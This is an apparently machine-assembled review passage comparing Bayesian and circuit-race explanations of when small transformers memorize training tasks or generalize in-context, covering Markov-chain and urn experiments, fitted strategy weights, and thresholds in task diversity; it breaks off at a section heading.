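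$$G_1(j) = \frac{n_j + 1}{t + 10} \qquad\qquad G_2(j) = \frac{n_{ij} + 1}{n_i + 10}$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of times state $j$ occurs, $n_{ij}$ is the number of times $j$ comes directly after $i$, and $n_i$ is the number of moves out of $i$. The two memorizing predictors average the stored tables, weighting each chain by the probability that the context came from it. M1 calculates that probability from how often each state occurs, and M2 from which states follow which. Both then use the current state to look up the next one in the averaged table. M2 and G2 are the best possible memorizing and generalizing predictors for this task, so they serve as M and G in the two-strategy model.

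A smaller example with two states, A and B, shows how the four strategies can differ. One training chain stays in its current state 90% of the time, and the other stays 10% of the time. The context is AAAAABBBBB.

| Predictor | What it uses | Chance that B comes next |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | 5 of the 10 states are B | 0.50 |
| G2 | all 4 moves out of B led back to B | 0.83 |
| M1 | A and B are equally common, which fits both chains | 0.50 |
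| M2 | 8 of the 9 moves stayed put, which fits the first chain | 0.90 |

A memorizing predictor can get worse on a new chain as the context gets longer. Park and colleagues calculated that with ten states, the stored chain closest to a new one is usually a poorer match than the plain average of all the stored chains. The predictor stays near that average when the context is too short to single out one stored chain, but settles on the closest chain as the context grows.

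### The order in which they appear

Park and colleagues used two tests to identify a network's strategy. The first shuffles the context, which destroys the information about pairs of consecutive states but keeps the frequency of each state, so it worsens the predictions only of networks that use pairs. The second compares the network's predictions on a new chain with the training chains and with an equally large set of fresh chains. A memorizing network's predictions are closer to the training chains, while a generalizing network's are equally close to both sets.

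Networks always used single-state frequencies before they used pairs. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) had already reported this order, with a slow start followed by a rapid switch to pairs. The next stage depended on D. With 64 chains, the network moved from G1 to G2 and then, after about 1,000 steps, slowly towards M2. With very few chains, it reached M2 without passing through G2, and with 2,048 it was still at G2 when training ended.

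Gibson and colleagues found much the same with sequences of 256 states and up to a million training steps. Their networks started close to G1 at almost every D. With few chains, they moved briefly to M1 and then gradually to M2. With more chains, they switched abruptly from G1 to G2, at a time that did not depend on D.

The order depends on more than the data. In most of their experiments, Park and colleagues used rotary position embeddings, which encode how far apart two positions are. When they let the network learn its own position embeddings instead, a network trained on 128 chains spent a long time at M1 before it used pairs, and the smallest D at which G2 appeared rose from 64 to 256. In another experiment, each token stood for the latest move rather than the latest state, so the network didn't have to join neighbouring states, and the M1 phase disappeared.

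Neither change gives the ideal predictors more information, so their losses stay the same. The changes affect only how hard each strategy is for the transformer to build. A network four times as wide, trained with the same amount of computation, showed G2 only with 1,024 or more chains. Park and colleagues think wider networks memorize faster, which leaves G2 less chance to appear.

### Weights fitted one checkpoint at a time

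Near the boundaries between strategies, a single label describes a network poorly. Park and colleagues therefore looked for the mixture of all four predictors that came closest to the network's output $h$:

$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\Big\| h - \sum_{a} w_a\, P_a \Big\|^2\right], \qquad w_a \ge 0, \quad \sum_a w_a = 1$$

where $P_a$ stands for the predictions of G1, G2, M1 and M2 in turn. They repeated the fit for every network at every checkpoint. The remaining error was around 0.001 in most places and rose to about 0.005 at the boundaries.

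The fit is most informative at those boundaries. Inside a region where one strategy has nearly all the weight, a small error shows only that this strategy describes the network well. At a boundary, a small error would show that the network averages strategies. The match there is slightly worse, but still close. The researchers also checked that the method doesn't find patterns with just any set of predictors. With four arbitrary predictors, the weights hardly changed during training, and when the researchers added them to the real predictors, they got almost no weight.

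This method and the Bayesian model both describe a network as a weighted average, but this method fits the weights separately at each checkpoint. Because the four weights sum to 1, each checkpoint needs three free numbers, while Wurgaft and colleagues use three for a whole map of 11 networks. The separate fits can show how the weights change, but they can't predict them at a checkpoint that nobody has measured.

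In their one real prediction, Park and colleagues fitted the weights on sequences from training chains and used them to calculate the network's error on new chains. The calculated error fell and rose at about the same times as the measured error, but it was always slightly too high. They tentatively suggest that familiar sequences trigger M2 more strongly than unfamiliar ones do. That would be evidence against the Bayesian model's assumption that the weights stay fixed once training ends. They also describe networks trained on 32 chains in which the mixture of M2 and G1 changes with the length of the context. The effect on new chains was small, so fixed weights may still be a good approximation.

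### The circuits behind the strategies

To find the circuits, Gibson and colleagues took each connection between two components, replaced its signal with the average over many sequences, and measured how much the network's predictions changed. They kept the connections that mattered most, then checked that the resulting circuits preserved much of the network's performance.

- **G1** has the simplest circuit. The first attention layer averages over the whole context, which gives the frequency of each state, and a feed-forward layer turns the frequencies into a prediction.
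- **M1** starts with the same average. The feed-forward layers combine it with the current state to retrieve a stored set of probabilities.
- **G2** uses the same kind of induction circuit as label copying, starting with attention to the previous state, but averages over all the matches it finds.
- **M2** also looks at the previous state in its first layer. A feed-forward layer then encodes each pair of neighbouring states, the second attention layer averages the codes over the context, and another feed-forward layer turns the average and the current state into a prediction.

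In M2, the averaged code serves as a label for the chain. To test this, the researchers ran the network on a sequence from one chain and replaced that sequence's averaged code with the code from another chain's sequence. The network then predicted the next state using the second chain's probabilities. Park and colleagues had found related evidence when they reconstructed training chains from the feed-forward neurons, which they could do when a network was using M2 but not when it was using G2.

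G2 and M2 share their first step, much as the two strategies that Singh and colleagues studied share a second layer. So G2 and M2 are not separate mechanisms, although the Bayesian model treats them as independent hypotheses.

Gibson and colleagues also worked out why G2 appears so suddenly. In a reduced transformer, two numbers control the circuit: $a$, the strength of attention to the previous state, and $b$, the strength of matching in the second layer. While the network is still at G1, with sequences of length $T$, they grow at rates of about

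$$\frac{da}{dN} \propto \frac{F}{3T}, \qquad \frac{db}{dN} \propto \frac{I \ln T}{3T}$$

$F$ and $I$ are small positive numbers that come from accidental regularities in the chains. For example, a random chain is slightly more likely than chance to return to the state it was in two steps earlier, so the previous state is a weak clue. Both numbers grow slowly for a long time, and once they are large enough, the loss drops steeply.

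In this theory, the waiting time grows as $T/\ln T$, so sequences four times as long (1,024 states instead of 256) delay G2 by a factor of about 3.2. An ideal Bayesian learner would need fewer training steps with longer sequences, because each one holds more evidence that pairs matter. The predicted delay occurred in simple transformers trained with plain gradient descent, but not with the rotary position embeddings and AdamW optimizer used in the main experiments. The result is therefore a reason for caution about the Bayesian account, but does not refute it.

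### A threshold near 94 chains

Whether a network ever develops G2 depends on a lower threshold in D. Gibson and colleagues measured how much the second attention layer behaves like an induction head, and searched for the smallest D at which this measure passed a fixed level during 10,000 training steps. The answer was about 94 chains. (They place a separate, upper threshold near 7,000, above which they expect G2 to last.)

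They explain the lower threshold as a race between G2 and M1. G2 takes about the same time to form whatever D is, while memorizing takes longer as D grows. To show how an early lead could settle the outcome, they write the network's prediction as a mixture of two circuits:

$$h = \theta\, h_{\text{mem}} + (1 - \theta)\, h_{\text{gen}}$$

Training shifts $\theta$ to favor whichever circuit gives the correct next state a higher probability. If M1 assigns that state a probability of 0.3 and a half-formed G2 assigns it 0.1, $\theta$ rises. But $\theta$ also multiplies the gradient to the memorizing circuit, and $1 - \theta$ multiplies the gradient to the generalizing one. When $\theta$ rises from 0.5 to 0.95, G2 receives only about a tenth of its former gradient and may never finish forming.

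This has the same form as the weighted average in the Bayesian model, and in both cases the weight moves towards the better predictor. But the Bayesian model compares finished predictors, while in the race each circuit's predictions are still improving, and the weight affects how fast they improve. A circuit that would eventually predict better can therefore lose because it starts late. This argument is a sketch that explains why there could be a threshold, but it doesn't predict a value near 94.

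### What a four-strategy Bayesian model would predict

The Markov-chain task is the example that Wurgaft and colleagues gave when they called adding predictors straightforward. They would add the choice between single states and pairs to the choice between memorizing and generalizing. Their paper doesn't carry out the extension, and neither do Gibson and colleagues, who cite it. (Gautam Reddy is an author of both papers, so the two accounts don't come from rival camps.)

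The two choices can't be independent of each other. With few chains and a long context, M1 can usually identify the chain without counting pairs, so pairs add little. For a generalizing network, they make a large difference. The model would need a separate score for each of the four strategies. The natural choice is

$$S_Q = -E\,L_Q - C_Q, \qquad E = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}, \qquad C_Q = \ln 2 \cdot K_Q^{\beta}$$

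with each strategy's weight proportional to $e^{S_Q}$. $L_Q$ is the strategy's loss on the training chains, $K_Q$ is its compressed size, and $E$ is the evidence accumulated so far. With only two strategies, this gives back the original formula.

G2 leads at some point in training only if it overtakes G1 before M2 overtakes it, which requires

$$\frac{C_{G2} - C_{G1}}{L_{G1} - L_{G2}} \;<\; \frac{C_{M2} - C_{G2}}{L_{G2} - L_{M2}}$$

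The left side is the evidence G2 needs to overtake G1. It hardly depends on D, which agrees with the constant timing that Gibson and colleagues observed. The right side grows with D because M2 has to store more chains. The Bayesian model would therefore also have a lower threshold, without a race between circuits.

For example, let the losses of G1, G2 and M2 be 2.3, 2.1 and 1.9, and let the complexity terms of G1 and G2 be 4 and 6. If M2's complexity term is 7, the lead passes directly from G1 to M2 when the evidence reaches 7.5. If M2's complexity term is 20, G2 leads while the evidence is between 10 and 70. G2 takes the lead only if M2's complexity term is above 8. At exactly 8, all three strategies tie when the evidence reaches 10.

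M1 is harder to explain. It has to store the same tables as M2, and its code would be about as long, so the two should compress to nearly the same size. M1 also has the higher loss. Under a prior based on compressed file size, it would have little chance of ever being the dominant strategy. Yet networks pass through an M1 phase, and Park and colleagues could remove or prolong that phase by changing the tokens or the position embeddings. M1 counts as simple only if "simple" means easy for a transformer to build.

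### Changing the speed of one circuit

Both accounts predict a threshold, so finding one doesn't favor either account. Gibson and colleagues therefore tried to move the threshold by slowing G2. They cut the gradient for attention to the previous state to a tenth of its normal size, and trained these networks for ten times as many steps so that a slow circuit would still have time to form. The threshold roughly doubled.

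The Bayesian model has difficulty explaining this. The intervention changes how the weights move during training, but any given setting of the weights still makes the same predictions. The training chains, the four losses and the compressed sizes all stay the same. Refitting $\alpha$ or $\gamma$ wouldn't help, since neither appears in the condition for G2 to lead. They determine how many steps it takes to accumulate a given amount of evidence, which affects every strategy alike. A different $\beta$ could move the threshold, but $\beta$ is supposed to describe how strongly the network penalizes complexity in general, and slowing one attention pattern shouldn't change that.

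The experiment has limits. M2 also needs attention to the previous state, so the intervention slows both pair-based strategies. The researchers checked that networks trained on few chains still learned M1 at the normal speed, which the race requires. They predicted the direction of the shift but not its size, and a tenfold cut in one gradient only doubled the threshold. The published comparison uses four random seeds.

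In a second experiment, they sped up memorizing by adding a signal that identified which chain had produced each sequence. They gave each chain its own learned list of numbers and added that list to the input of the last feed-forward layer. The threshold rose about tenfold, while networks trained on many chains learned G2 as quickly as before.

That shift is larger, but it distinguishes the two accounts less clearly. Memorizing is easier for a network that already has the chain's identity, because it doesn't have to infer the chain and can't guess the wrong one. Both the loss and the complexity of memorizing should fall, so the Bayesian model would also predict a higher threshold, though perhaps not one ten times as high. Having to identify one of 94 chains adds at most $\ln 94$, or about 4.5 nats, per sequence to the loss of an ideal M2, which is less than 0.02 nats per state when the sequence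 has 256 states. The code for identifying a chain is also short compared with the stored tables. For a transformer, however, the circuit that identifies the chain may be a large part of what it has to learn.

### Networks that split into two groups

Gibson and colleagues also trained 64 networks on 94 chains, changing only the random seed. Most either developed G2 early or still had not developed it after 50,000 steps. This split poses the same problem for the Bayesian formula as the split in Nguyen and Reddy's classification task. The formula predicts that, at the threshold in the worked example, every network gives each of the three strategies a third of the weight.

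In defense of the model, slight differences between seeds could put almost every network clearly on one side of the threshold if the weights change very steeply near it. If every complexity term in the example were 100 times as large, the threshold would stay in the same place relative to the other terms, but a 1% change in M2's term would take G2's highest weight from a third to about 1% in one direction or 96% in the other. However, terms this large would also make the later switch from G2 to M2 abrupt, and both teams found that networks make that switch slowly.

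Another possible answer is that each network is a single draw from the posterior rather than an average over it. Half the seeds would then adopt a strategy with a posterior probability of one half. This fits the split at 94 chains, but not the gradual mixing of G2 and M2 within one network. The model would need to explain why networks adopt a single strategy at one boundary and average at the other. The race provides an explanation, because G2's circuit forms abruptly, so a network either forms it or doesn't, while M2 can gradually replace a working G2.

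### A prior that belongs to the learner

The most natural defence is that the prior depends on the learner. Wurgaft and colleagues already say that their fitted parameters depend on the transformer's learning dynamics. If attention to the previous state is slow to learn, one could say the learner has a lower prior for G2, which should raise the threshold.

That defence requires abandoning more than the compressed files. Slowing the gradient doesn't change what any weight setting computes, so it also leaves the learning coefficient of singular learning theory unchanged, even though that measure of complexity depends on the network. To account for the shift, the prior has to depend on the training algorithm as well as the architecture. Such a prior no longer follows from description length, and if researchers adjust it only after seeing which strategy appears, it can't explain why that strategy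 appeared.

Measuring the prior separately would avoid the circularity. One could time each of the four circuits on its own, as Nguyen and Reddy did with memorizing, replace the compressed sizes with the measured speeds, and compare the predicted weights with those Park and colleagues fitted at each checkpoint. Shared parts would complicate the timing, since G2 and M2 depend on the same first step and neither can learn it entirely independently of the other in the full network.

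## How long does generalization last, and can it last forever?

Researchers agree that in the urn, regression and Markov-chain settings, a network that fully minimized its training loss would predict like the memorizing predictor, M, but they disagree about whether training ever reaches that minimum when the task diversity, D, is high.

Raventós and colleagues concluded that above a threshold in D, longer training only brings a network closer to the generalizing predictor, G. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that such networks are still moving towards the memorizing predictor, M, though the time they need grows faster than D and may become infinite. Gibson and colleagues estimate that with more than about 7,000 Markov chains, their networks would never start to memorize. Cagnetta and Christensen hold that every sufficiently flexible learner eventually memorizes unless something restricts it.

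### Approaching both predictors at once

Raventós and colleagues expected the change from M to G to become perfectly sharp as the number of sequences per task goes to infinity, which would make the threshold permanent. Their main evidence is that networks above the threshold were still approaching G after 2 million steps. These networks also ended up in the same region of weight space as networks trained on unlimited tasks, with no large rise in training loss on the straight line between the two sets of weights. For networks trained on fewer than $2^{13}$ tasks, the rise was large.

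Wurgaft and colleagues present relative distance as a refutation because it rose in their regression runs with 256 and 512 tasks even as the network moved closer to the generalizing predictor, G.

Both observations can be true of the same network. With squared error, the distance $d$ from each predictor has two parts:

$$d(h,G) = e + p^2\, d(G,M), \qquad d(h,M) = e + (1-p)^2\, d(G,M)$$

Here $p$ is the weight on M, which equals the relative distance, and $e$ is the error that no mixture of M and G can remove. As the network gets better at carrying out the two strategies, $e$ falls. Suppose M and G are 0.2 apart:

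| Stage of training | Remaining error ($e$) | Weight on M ($p$) | Distance to G | Distance to M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.101 | 0.281 |
| Middle | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.028 | 0.148 |
| Late | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.060 | 0.060 |

Between the early and middle stages, the network gets much closer to G even though its weight on M quadruples, and it moves away from G only later. The drift towards M can therefore continue while the distance to G shrinks. A rising relative distance doesn't necessarily mean that generalization is getting worse, because performance on new tasks depends on the distance to G. The relative distance also may never reach 0.5, since many networks trained at a constant learning rate levelled off before full memorization.

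The example also distinguishes the step at which a network begins to move away from G from the later crossover time, N*, when the weights are equal. Raventós and colleagues measured the first, which grew roughly as $D^{0.47}$. N* can grow much faster than D without contradicting that result.

The refutation also relies on a much weaker condition for being past the threshold. Wurgaft and colleagues count a network as past it if the network still generalizes after 100,000 steps. The thresholds in the original regression experiments were all above 2,000 tasks, and with 256 or 512 tasks, Raventós and colleagues also saw the smaller network approach G and later leave it. Wurgaft and colleagues' urn networks did drift towards M at higher diversity, but nobody has shown the same drift above the threshold in the original regression setting.

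The learning-rate schedule also weakens the case for permanence. In the 2-million-step runs, the learning rate rose for 250,000 steps and then fell linearly to zero. The last tenth of the run accounted for only about 1% of the learning rate summed over the whole run, so the network had almost stopped changing by then, regardless of which strategy it was moving toward. Raventós and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes from finite runs with a decaying learning rate.

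### Measured crossover times

Wurgaft and colleagues measured crossover times in the urn setting, with 8 ball types and 128 draws per sequence. They trained networks for 100,000 steps on 128 or fewer urns, 2 million steps on 256 urns and 10 million steps on 512 urns, lowering the learning rate during training.

The crossover time grew faster than the number of urns, D. If it had grown in proportion to D, a network that needed 100,000 steps for 128 urns would have needed 400,000 for 512. The team allowed 25 times that many. The measurements matched the formula for N* except at the last two points, where the networks switched later than predicted. Wurgaft and colleagues think annealing loses its effect in long runs.

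Those late points support faster-than-linear growth, but they also show that the formula fails in the longest runs. This matters for forecasts about thousands of tasks because the waits would be even longer. Limited capacity probably doesn't explain the delay. An urn with 8 ball types has 7 free proportions, so describing 512 urns takes 3,584 numbers, and the network has about 49,000 weights in its attention and feed-forward layers.

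The growth rate also depends on whether training is measured in steps or in total learning rate, a rough measure of how far the weights can move. The learning rate fell as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so its total grew only as $\sqrt{N}$. A crossover time that grows as $D^{1.5}$ in steps would grow as $D^{0.75}$ in total learning rate, which is slower than linear. Part of the faster-than-linear growth may therefore come from the learning-rate schedule. Repeating the test at a constant learning rate would settle this, if the networks reached the crossover.

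### When M and G predict alike

Wurgaft and colleagues point out that N* could become infinite if the loss gap closed, and generalization would then persist however long training lasted.

For any finite number of randomly drawn urns, though, the gap is above zero. Over a sequence of 128 draws, G loses about 9.2 nats on average because it has to estimate the urn. M loses at most $\ln D$ nats because it only has to identify the urn. M's average advantage over a whole sequence is therefore at least

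$$9.2 - \ln D$$

That is about 3 nats with 512 urns and 0.9 with 4,096. Beyond about 10,000 urns this bound is no longer useful, and the true advantage shrinks towards zero without reaching it. The formula predicts that waits become impossibly long, but it gives no value of D at which generalization becomes permanent.

If M and G also make similar predictions on new tasks, it hardly matters which one the network uses. A network that had memorized ten million urns would do well on new urns too. A long wait before the network switches to M matters when M is slightly better on the training tasks but clearly worse on new ones, which can happen in regression even when D is very large. Raventós and colleagues found that, with about a million tasks, M's predictions on new tasks moved further from those of ridge regression as the lists grew from 8 numbers to 32. The trained transformers stayed close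 to ridge regression throughout.

### A limit near 7,000 chains

Gibson and colleagues measured how long their networks used G2, the generalizing strategy based on pairs of states, before training loss fell below that of the ideal G2 predictor. A network can get below that loss only by memorizing something about its chains. The drop marks the first clear benefit from memorizing, so it can come well before the crossover at a relative distance of 0.5.

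The waiting time rose steeply with the number of chains, and the researchers fitted it with a curve that becomes infinite at a finite D:

$$\Delta N \propto \left(D_2^{*} - D\right)^{-2}, \qquad D_2^{*} \approx 7{,}000$$

Ignoring the fit's linear offset, the wait would be 4 times as long with 4,000 chains as with 1,000, 36 times as long with 6,000, and 3,600 times as long with 6,900.

Nobody has observed an infinite wait before memorization. Each point on the curve is a median over four random seeds, and the limit is extrapolated from the runs that finished. Many curves rise steeply without becoming infinite, and the runs that could show whether this one does are closest to the limit and take the longest. Gibson and colleagues point out that the loss keeps falling slowly in such runs, so the networks might still memorize with enough training.

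Their other estimate, about 5,000 chains, comes from extrapolating the fraction of chains that a network memorizes. They consider the two estimates consistent, which is fair for rough extrapolations. But a network trained on 6,000 chains should eventually begin to memorize if the limit is 7,000, and never begin if it is 5,000.

Gibson and colleagues suggest the limit comes from the network's capacity. A chain with ten states has 90 free probabilities, so 7,000 chains have 630,000. A two-layer transformer of width 64 with the usual proportions has only about 100,000 weights in its main layers, so a limit in the thousands is plausible.

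To find the bottleneck, the researchers built a reduced version of the circuit for M2, the memorizing strategy based on pairs. It keeps only the encoder for pairs of states, the averaging step and the decoder that makes the prediction, so it can't form an induction head. They then searched for the number of chains at which the reduced circuit's training loss was no longer lower than G2's.

Adding a layer to the encoder hardly changed that number, but removing a hidden layer from the decoder cut it by a factor of ten. The number also grew roughly exponentially with the length of the averaged code, up to a length of about 100, which is the number of entries in a chain's table. The main difficulty seems to be turning the code into the right probabilities rather than telling the chains apart. These results are for the reduced circuit. For the full transformer, Gibson and colleagues describe capacity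 as the likely cause of the limit.

Limited storage can't be the whole explanation. If the fraction of memorized chains falls to zero as D increases, the number of memorized chains must eventually fall too, whereas a store of fixed size would stay full. One possible reason for the fall is that each chain appears in only one in every D sequences, so memorizing it reduces the average loss less as D grows. That would also slow learning, making it hard to tell whether a network will never memorize the chains or just needs more training.

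The regression thresholds give mixed evidence for a capacity limit. The larger transformer of Raventós and colleagues has about 1.6 million weights in its main layers and the smaller one about 200,000. Their thresholds differ by about the same factor of eight. But widening the larger network did not move its threshold, although a simple capacity limit predicts that it would.

### Is memorizing inevitable?

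Cagnetta and Christensen call transience inevitable as the corpus grows, unless the switch is prevented by regularization (such as a penalty on large weights) or by limits on the network's parameters or training budget. Their claim is about the number of documents in a fixed corpus, not the number of training steps.

The minimum corpus size needed for memorizing grows in proportion to D. Crossover times can still grow faster, because they aren't set by this minimum alone. The urn networks of Wurgaft and colleagues passed it within their first few steps.

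The inevitability claim excludes networks with too few parameters, so it is also compatible with a limit near 7,000 chains. Cagnetta and Christensen used wider networks for more urns, so their experiments don't show whether a network of fixed size would keep memorizing as D grows.

Their claim conflicts with a permanent threshold in a network that has enough capacity and no regularization. But it assumes the network is well optimized, and no theorem guarantees that gradient descent will move the network from G to M. Without such a theorem, the claim amounts to little more than that M has the lowest loss.

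Regularization could make generalization permanent even with unlimited training. Suppose training minimizes the loss plus a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on the squared size of the weights, $\|w\|^2$. M is then the better solution only if

$$\Delta L > \lambda\left(\|w_M\|^2 - \|w_G\|^2\right)$$

where $\Delta L$ is M's advantage in average loss. Neither side grows with training time. In the Bayesian formula, by contrast, the evidence for M keeps accumulating until it outweighs any fixed complexity penalty. As D rises, $\Delta L$ shrinks and M probably needs larger weights, so above some D the penalized objective would favour G for good.

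This fits the finding that weight decay lowers the threshold. Raventós and colleagues also found a threshold without weight decay and suggested that training may regularize the network implicitly. The threshold would be permanent only if this implicit regularization stayed strong as training continued, which nobody has measured.

### How to separate a capacity limit from a long wait

Longer runs alone can't prove that a network will never memorize. A better experiment would start with a network that already does. Researchers could train a network to copy M2's outputs on 10,000 Markov chains, then switch it to ordinary training on the same chains.

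If the network could not copy M2 well enough to beat G2, but an otherwise identical network with a larger decoder could, limited capacity would be the likely cause. The comparison is needed because poor optimization could also prevent copying. If the original network did copy M2 and kept matching it under ordinary training, it would have enough capacity, and networks trained in the usual way would not have found that solution yet. If it copied M2 and then drifted back to G2, the training process would favour generalizing, as expected under implicit regularization.

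A test that needs less compute would track the number of memorized chains in long runs with more than 7,000 chains, using a learning rate that doesn't fall to zero. If the number kept rising, that would be evidence that memorization eventually replaces generalization after a long wait. It would be harder to interpret a number that stayed near zero, since either a capacity limit or a very slow start to memorization could explain it.

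## In what sense are these networks Bayesian?

Calling these networks Bayesian can mean three things. The first is that a network's predictions match those of a Bayesian predictor, such as the memorizing predictor M or the generalizing predictor G. The second is that training shifts weight between M and G as Bayes' rule would. The third is that the network represents those weights internally and uses them to compute its output. Evidence for one claim isn't necessarily evidence for another, and the claim about predictions has by far the best support.

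### Matching predictions

A network can match a Bayesian predictor without applying Bayes' rule. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes in-context learning as "amortized" inference. During training, the network learns a function from contexts to predictions that approximates what Bayes' rule would give, then applies it to every new context. The network also inherits the assumptions built into its training data, even where they are wrong.

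Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, tested this by training one transformer on flips of coins whose chance of heads was either 0.2 or 0.8, and a second on flips of coins whose chance could be anything between 0 and 1. The first network should predict like M with two stored tasks, and the second like G. On sequences from the two coins, M should save 2.290 bits over 256 predictions compared with G. The first network saved 2.293 bits compared with the second.

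They also checked whether a network fails in the same way as the Bayesian predictor. They trained it on symbols that each combined the states of two independent Markov chains, then scrambled the symbols' labels at test time. A predictor that assumes independent chains can never fully adapt to this. After 1,024 symbols, the Bayesian predictor's loss was 2.299 bits per symbol higher than that of a predictor given the scrambled source, and the network's was 2.309 bits higher.

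Matching a Bayesian formula means less if the theorist can choose both the prior and the evidence. Gibson and colleagues write all four of their Markov-chain strategies as Bayes predictors that differ in their priors and in the statistic they take from the context. G1 and M1 fit the general formula even though they ignore the order of the states when they infer the chain, and so discard evidence an ideal learner would use.

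### The "non-Bayesian" label

Raventós and colleagues put "non-Bayesian" in the title of their 2023 paper because they took the prior from the training data. That prior gives each of the D training tasks probability 1/D and every other task probability zero, and M is the optimal predictor under it. A network that predicts like G gives weight to tasks that the prior rules out and has a higher training loss, so it isn't Bayesian by this standard, even if it does well on new tasks.

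Wurgaft and colleagues reply that G is Bayes-optimal for the distribution from which the experimenter drew the tasks. They add that a learner with a prior preference for simple predictors can rationally favour G while the evidence for M is still weak. They see the question about in-context learning (ICL) as "not whether ICL is Bayesian, but under what assumptions is it Bayesian". They cautiously answer that it is approximately Bayesian, given a simplicity bias and slow learning from data.

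The two groups largely agree about the behavior and disagree about what the learner should know. M is optimal for a learner that already knows all D tasks, which a network at the start of training does not. Cagnetta and Christensen's ideal learner, which doesn't know the urns in advance either, begins at G and moves to M without any preference for short programs. Early generalization is therefore compatible with Bayes' rule even without a simplicity prior. However, it lasts much longer in a trained network than in this ideal learner, and that difference still needs explaining.

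Wurgaft and colleagues account for the delay partly by discounting the evidence, which ordinary Bayesian updating doesn't do. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the first 10,000 training steps supply as much evidence as the next 30,000. The discount also makes the order of the data matter. If researchers trained a network on two lists of tasks in turn, the natural extension of the formula would give a different result for each order, whereas a posterior with a fixed likelihood would be the same either way. So training follows, at best, a modified version of Bayes' rule.

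### Should the context change the weights?

The formula's fixed weights are a further departure from full Bayesian averaging, which would adjust them according to how well each predictor explains the context:

$$\eta(s_{<i}) = \eta(N, D) + \ln \frac{M(s_{<i})}{G(s_{<i})}$$

Here $\eta$ is the log odds of M, and $M(s_{<i})$ and $G(s_{<i})$ are the probabilities the predictors assign to the whole context. In their appendix, Wurgaft and colleagues call the trained weight a "pretraining prior", which suggests that the context should update it. But their final formula multiplies each weight only by the predictor's output for the next item.

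The difference is small in the earlier urn example, with training urns that are 90% and 30% red and a context of 5 red and 5 blue balls. M gives that sequence a probability of about 0.00021 and G about 0.00036, so the context favours G by about 1.7 to 1. It grows quickly in longer contexts. Suppose training has left M and G with equal weight:

| Context | Context's odds for G over M | Updated weight on M | Chance of red, updated weights | Chance of red, fixed weights |
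|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 red, 5 blue | 1.7 to 1 | 36% | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| 10 red, 10 blue | 3.1 to 1 | 24% | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 25 red, 25 blue | 27 to 1 | 3.5% | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| 50 red, 50 blue | 1,500 to 1 | 0.07% | 0.50 | 0.40 |

This matters most for new tasks. With fixed weights, M dominates on every context once its trained log odds are above 0, whereas with updated weights they would have to be above 7.3 for M to dominate on the longest context in the table. A network that updated its weights would therefore keep generalizing in long contexts well after the formula predicts it would stop, and would lose the ability to generalize in short contexts first.

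The two rules also differ on training tasks. With 512 urns, M has an average advantage of about 3 nats per sequence, so a learner that updates its weights would typically move from even odds to about 20 to 1 in favour of M over a sequence. Researchers could look for this shift by measuring relative distance separately at early and late positions in the context.

Transformers can learn to update weights of this kind. Feder and Urbanke trained networks on an equal mixture of three families of Markov chains, without labeling the sequences by family. The ideal predictor weights the three families by how well each explains the symbols so far. After four symbols, four-layer networks were within about 0.005 bits of this ideal. But all three families were in the training data, so training rewarded the network for telling them apart. In the urn experiments, no training sequence comes from a new urn,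 so the network isn't trained to recognize one.

### A consistency test

When the order of the data carries no information, as with draws from an urn, a Bayesian learner's predictions have to be consistent over time. Let the learner imagine the next draw $y$, using its own probabilities, and then predict the draw after that. Averaged over the possible values of $y$, the new prediction must equal the current one:

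$$\sum_{y} h(y \mid s)\, h(k \mid s, y) = h(k \mid s)$$

Statisticians call this the martingale property. It is a useful test because researchers don't need to know the learner's prior. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) applied it to language models, reported violations and concluded that the models' in-context learning isn't Bayesian. A violation shows that no prior makes the predictions exactly Bayesian, but they could still be approximately Bayesian.

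M and G each satisfy the property, but a fixed mixture of them generally does not. In the urn example with equal weights, the chance of red is 0.4043 after 5 red and 5 blue balls. One more red ball would raise it to 0.4317, and one more blue would lower it to 0.3814. The average of these, weighted by the chance of each draw, is 0.4017, slightly below 0.4043. The formula of Wurgaft and colleagues therefore predicts a small violation, about a quarter of a percentage point per draw in this example. Updating the weights after each draw would eliminate it.

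The effect of the violation grows over a long continuation. M soon settles on the urn with 30% red, or occasionally the one with 90%. Its predictions change the mix of balls in the sequence, which changes G's counts. Under fixed weights, every continuation eventually drifts to one of the stored urns, even if M has only a small weight. Under updated weights, only about 36% would end at a stored urn, and the rest would settle at other proportions. The long continuations that Aswadi and colleagues used to infer a network's beliefs could therefore show which rule a network near the boundary follows, although the drift is slow when M's weight is small.

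### Weights inside the network

Wurgaft and colleagues predict outputs without looking inside the network, and they leave open how it might weight the two strategies. The best evidence from inside networks is about how they weight individual tasks. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained small transformers on three tasks at a time, using biased dice (urns with six ball types), linear regression or Markov chains. For each task, they averaged the network's hidden states (its intermediate values) at the end of long contexts to get a characteristic direction.

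With shorter contexts, the hidden state in the middle layers was close to a weighted average of the three directions, and the weights closely followed the correct posterior probabilities of the tasks. To test whether the network uses these weights, the researchers replaced them with random ones. The outputs moved towards the predictions for the new mixture. In the dice task, the KL divergence from those predictions fell from 0.11 to 0.03.

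These are the weights that M needs for averaging its stored tasks. They aren't weights on M and G, and the paper doesn't identify any internal quantity that corresponds to $p_M$. But another of its experiments bears on whether such a weight could be fixed. The researchers trained networks on three common tasks that produced 90% of the sequences and many rare tasks that shared the other 10%. They then removed selected directions from the hidden states and measured how much of the benefit of having a context was lost:

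| Directions removed | Benefit lost on common tasks | Benefit lost on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Those that encode the common tasks | 84% to 211% | at most 13% |
| A nearly perpendicular set | 2% to 4% | 85% to nearly 100% |

A loss above 100% means the network did worse than it would have without using the context. A network that averaged two strategies in fixed proportions would need both for every sequence, so damaging either should hurt both kinds of task. This network seems to rely on different components depending on the context, which looks like updating the weights on the two strategies. But M could behave similarly, because it would also use the context to choose between common and rare tasks, and with enough rare tasks its predictions on a new task would resemble G's.

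### Does gradient descent sample from a posterior?

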